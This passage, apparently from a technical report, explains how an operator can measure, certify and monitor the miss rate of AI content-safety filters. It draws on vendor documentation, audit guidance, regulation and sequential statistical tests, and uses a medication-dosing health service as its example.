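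An earlier AWS blog post, *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, is more specific. In the company's own tests, the newer of its two classifier tiers had a recall of over 78% and a balanced accuracy of over 88% across 14 common languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless items allowed. If the figures were exactly 78% and 88%, the miss rate would be 22% and the over-block rate 2%. At those rates, the filter would miss 220 of the health service's 1,000 harmful drafts a month and block about 20,000 harmless ones. But the post gives neither the number of test items nor the filter strength, so a customer cannot calculate a bound or match the result to its own settings.

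OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a score for each category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance at every possible threshold and is 1 for a perfect classifier. A customer cannot use it to calculate the miss rate at their own threshold. The score also depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, which is roughly what a classifier guessing at random would score. OpenAI published the document in June 2026, but the tests date from the model's release in September 2024.

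The customer is better placed to measure the miss rate, because it has the traffic, chooses the settings and decides what counts as harm. Providers also leave this work to the customer in their terms and advice. In a 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft told customers to test their applications thoroughly, and it advises them to repeat their measurements after adding a filter. OpenAI describes its moderation scores as signals for the developer's own policy. AWS suggests that customers build a labelled test set of safe, harmful and borderline examples in several languages.

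A provider can make a promise that depends on the customer's configuration. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets conditions for defending customers against certain intellectual-property claims over a model's output. For open-ended text generation, the customer must set the detectors for copyrighted text and jailbreaks to block, not just label. If the customer uses the asynchronous filter, the commitment doesn't cover text that the filter flags as copied after the user has received it. The customer must also test its application for copied content, deal with any significant problem, keep the test report, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises.

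The commitment is a promise of legal defence rather than a statement about error rates, and it does not cover a dangerous dose. But a provider could vouch for a miss rate in the same way, by listing the configurations covered and the records a customer must keep.

An auditor can check only what the provider and customer disclose and what it tests itself. Under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, auditors should confirm that customers do not rely solely on providers' audits, and that independent assessments take place at least once a year and cover the customer's own configurations. Auditors should also review risks that providers have not fully mitigated, and ask staff how they respond when a provider updates or retrains a model. If the customer postpones a repair, the auditor checks whether the customer has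 formally accepted the risk. The health service would need a record of that acceptance if it kept giving doses for children relying on a 4.9% bound.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to read the provider's audit report for gaps that affect their own use, document their configurations, and agree with providers on who is responsible for each control.

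These are sensible checks of whether a customer manages its filter, but they do not show how well it works. For filtering replies, the Cloud Security Alliance asks for policies, red teaming and regularly updated metrics, but sets no sample size, confidence level or limit on misses. A customer might try to satisfy an auditor with a monthly count of blocked replies, which does not measure how many replies the filter should have blocked but missed.

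An auditor can recompute the certificate's 4.9% in a minute, but checking the count of dangerous doses takes much longer. Suppose the auditor's pharmacist rereads 200 of the 5,940 drafts that the original two pharmacists considered safe, and finds no dangerous doses. At 95% confidence, up to 1.5% of the 5,940, or about 88 drafts, could still contain one. That is more than the 60 the original two found, and each one the filter allowed would be a miss. The auditor could instead mix 59 drafts with known dangerous doses into the pile before the original two review it. If they flagged all 59, the upper bound on their own miss rate would be 5%, provided that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

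### What law and standards require

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is judged acceptable. They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. These requirements closely resemble the safety case described above, but providers choose suitable thresholds themselves, so the Act does not settle whether a 1% miss rate is good enough. The legal provider would probably be the health service's operator, which offers the finished system under its own name, rather than the company that sold it the filter.

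The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A service that only answers general questions about medicines may fall into neither group.

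In the United States, California's SB 53 has since January 2026 required the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. Under this law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The requirement may therefore cover a developer's filters against requests for weapons, but it is very unlikely to cover a health service's rule about doses.

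The Cloud Security Alliance recommends assessing providers against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An organisation can be certified by showing that it has suitable processes for managing AI, including assessing and treating risks. The standard sets no maximum miss rate, so two companies could both be certified even if one's filter missed ten times as much as the other's. No public scheme appears to certify a content filter's miss rate, so an operator that needs such a certificate has to produce or commission one.

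### Changes that call for a new test

| Change | Who learns of it first | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Whoever chooses the model version | New drafts for every claim |
| Filter's classifier | Provider | Stored drafts at once, then new ones |
| Threshold, category or written rule | Customer | Stored drafts, including those the old settings blocked, then new ones |
| Languages | Customer | A separate sample in each new language |
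| User mix | Customer | New drafts and the base rate |
| Application or streaming mode | Customer's developers | What appears on the screen |
| Definition of harm | Customer | Stored drafts with new labels |

The first row is easy to overlook because a new language model leaves the filter unchanged. Suppose a better model writes 30 dangerous doses for children a month instead of 60, but the remaining errors are subtler. If the filter's miss rate rises from 2% to 10% as a result, three dangerous doses get through each month instead of about one. The service is then more dangerous, even though the model makes fewer errors. Testing the filter on stored drafts from the old model would not reveal this.

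A change in users can have the same effect. If a charity for new parents begins to recommend the service, questions about infants may become more common, and the filter may be worse at judging doses by weight. The operator can detect such a shift from its figures on languages, topics and sources of visitors before anyone has labelled a draft.

A change in a service's users can require a change of classifier, and both then need testing. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes a Classic tier that supports English, French and Spanish, and a Standard tier that supports many more languages. A service on the Classic tier that gains Polish-speaking users should probably switch, but it would then need to test the new classifier on its existing traffic as well as in Polish. AWS recommends moving noncritical services first. It also accepts that customers may stay on the Classic tier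 if they tuned some thresholds there and have not retested them on the Standard tier. Microsoft tells customers to test thoroughly in any language in which Microsoft has not tested its main classifiers.

A change to the filter can leave some claims in its safety case valid. If each category has its own classifier, raising the threshold for sexual content should not affect the bound on dangerous doses. But rewording one rule in a language model's policy could affect every claim.

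### The classifier behind a saved version

The customer may not know that the classifier has changed. Amazon lets customers save numbered versions of a guardrail, its name for a configured filter. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* and *CreateGuardrailVersion* describe a version in similar terms, as a snapshot that customers take when they are satisfied with a set of configurations. Trend Micro, a security company, explains that the configuration in a numbered version stays fixed when someone edits the working draft. These descriptions concern the customer's settings and do not guarantee that the classifier will stay the same.

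Amazon comes closer to that promise when it describes tiers. It says that choosing a tier lets customers control when they adopt new capabilities. When it introduced the Standard tier, it kept existing guardrails on the Classic tier so that their behaviour would not change. The AWS blog post also describes guardrail profiles, which customers choose when they use the Standard tier, as a means of "controlling model versioning and future upgrades". The name of its example profile ends in "v1:0", which looks like a version number, but AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference* defines a profile by the regions that requests come from and the regions Amazon may send them to.

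A customer can therefore be fairly confident that Amazon will not move it to another tier without asking. It is less clear whether Amazon might update the classifier within a tier, and a saved version is not enough to show that the classifier is frozen. The operator should ask Amazon for a written answer and assume that the classifier can change until it has one.

OpenAI's *Moderations*, a reference for developers, lists a model called "latest" and one dated 26 September 2024 among the available models. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. The dated model is therefore the better basis for a certificate, although OpenAI may eventually retire it.

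A certificate for "Microsoft's default settings" would need to name the policy, because "default" can refer to different filters. In July 2024, Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* announced a new default policy called DefaultV2, which included detectors for jailbreaks and copyrighted text.

Two customers have reported changes in Microsoft's filter that they could not explain. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, reported that the filter had blocked a prompt containing a report of an injury as self-harm about 60% of the time. Some weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same model and settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft publishes no changelog for the classifiers and can adjust them without changing the API version. This explanation is plausible, but the moderator does not work for Microsoft.

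*Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026) is a similar report from a user at LG Electronics. The filter had blocked two requests in Korean, one for technology news and one for news about Yemen, as highly violent. It later graded them as low severity and let them through, although nobody had changed the settings. Microsoft's support staff supplied settings that blocked the prompts, and Lee confirmed that this resolved the issue. The staff's published summary does not mention a change of classifier, and one user's account does not establish that Microsoft changed anything. If Microsoft did, the change may well have been an improvement, since both requests look harmless. But even an improvement would end the sample certificate, because the bound was measured on the old classifier.

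### Monitoring between tests

The quickest way to detect a changed classifier is to send the filter the same stored drafts every day and compare its verdicts with the previous day's. Amazon's filter can be tested without running the language model, which AWS recommends to save money. If an update changes 1% of verdicts, a random set of 1,000 drafts will almost certainly include at least one whose verdict changed. If it changes 0.1%, the chance is about 63%. Verdicts are more likely to change for drafts that score close to the threshold, so the set should include plenty of these drafts.

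Some prompts need several attempts each day because the filter doesn't always block them. If a filter blocks a prompt 60% of the time, the chance of it letting the prompt through five times in a row is only 1% unless something has changed.

Stored drafts may also become too easy for the filter. OpenAI trained its moderation model partly on de-identified real-world data. If a provider trained its classifier on an operator's test drafts, the filter could do well on them and still miss new ones. Stored drafts also cannot show changes in the traffic. For both reasons, the operator also needs to label new drafts every month.

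Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, as testing many configurations does, so a 5% chance each month becomes 46% over a year. The operator can avoid this with a running score based on the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945.

Suppose the operator wants to know whether the miss rate on dangerous doses has risen from 1% to 5%. The score starts at 1. Each dangerous dose that the filter misses multiplies the score by 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5, and each one that the filter catches multiplies the score by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96. The operator raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

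At a true miss rate of 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95 ÷ 0.99) = 1,

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the operator checks. If the true miss rate is below 1%, the chance is lower still.

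Three misses among the first 47 dangerous doses trigger the alarm. If the miss rate is 5% from the start, the alarm sounds after 73 to 112 dangerous doses on average, or five to eight weeks at 60 a month.

A long period with few misses makes the score slower to react. After 180 dangerous doses with one miss, the score has fallen to about 0.003, so it has further to rise before it triggers an alarm. To limit this delay, the operator can start a new score each quarter and raise the alarm level to 80, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in any year at or below 5%. Detection then takes about two months on average if the rate rises at the start of a quarter.

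The miss rate can be 1% or higher even if no alarm has gone off. The operator can compute an upper bound that stays valid under continual checking, but it is much looser. With one common method, 60 clean drafts support a bound of about 11% instead of 4.9%. It therefore makes sense to base the certificate on a test period fixed in advance, such as September, and to use the running score only as a warning.

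Rare misses take far longer to show up when the operator can't narrow the search to a small group of drafts. Suppose the filter's miss rate across all harm rises from 5% to 20%, and the service delivers 200 harmful replies per million exchanges instead of 50. If the operator labels 3,000 random delivered replies a month, it will find a harmful one in fewer than half of the months. A running score designed to detect this change will take between 8 and 11.5 months on average to raise an alarm, and by then the service will have delivered more than 1,000 extra harmful replies. A three-month certificate would have come up for renewal at least twice in that time, and an operator that renewed it based on its monitoring alone would probably have certified a filter whose miss rate had quadrupled.
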